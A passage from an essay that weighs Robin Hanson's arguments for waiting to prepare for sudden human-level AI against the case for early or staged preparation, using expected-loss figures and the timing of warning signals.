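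The main reply, as AI Impacts summarised it, is that if AI arrives very quickly and in one place, people won't have time to prepare once they see it. Since nobody knows when that will be, they have to start now. Hanson accepted that this follows if one expects such an arrival, but he thought the argument's supporters overestimated the probability. Given the losses in the table, waiting is the best choice at his 2008 estimate of under 1 percent. At the estimate of over 10 percent that he attributed to Yudkowsky, the best choice is to prepare in stages, or to prepare early if the probability is above about 12 percent.

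They might also disagree about the losses. If waiting lost 2,000 in the abrupt future instead of 200, waiting would be the best policy only when the chance of that future was below about 0.15 percent, so a probability just under 1 percent would no longer justify it. Hanson also doubts the larger figure. He told AI Impacts that human values have changed enormously over history and could drift far in future without AI, so it wasn't clear to him that AI would destroy much more of what people value than other futures would.

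His point about concrete designs is harder to answer, because the case for early preparation depends on that preparation working. In the table, early preparation is assumed to prevent all the damage from an abrupt change, but people preparing for a machine nobody has designed may prepare for the wrong one. If early preparation had more than about a one in four chance of being useless, its expected loss in the abrupt future would exceed 63. Preparing in stages would then be better in both futures, provided its own loss in the abrupt future was still only 63. The argument from suddenness shows that later work may come too late, which isn't enough to show that early work will help.

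Preparing in stages can fail if the signal to begin the next stage comes too late. If the remaining preparations take five years and the signal comes two years before the change, most of them will be unfinished when it arrives. Watching the right measure can help, as watching aircraft range would have before the first Atlantic flight.

When Hanson gave the interview, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Companies now sell AI systems that write much of their makers' code, so someone could accept his rule and conclude that people should stop waiting, at least for problems they can study in these systems. The rule still gives a reason to wait on problems that would arise only in machines of a very different design. Whether to follow it for those problems depends on how suddenly such machines might appear.
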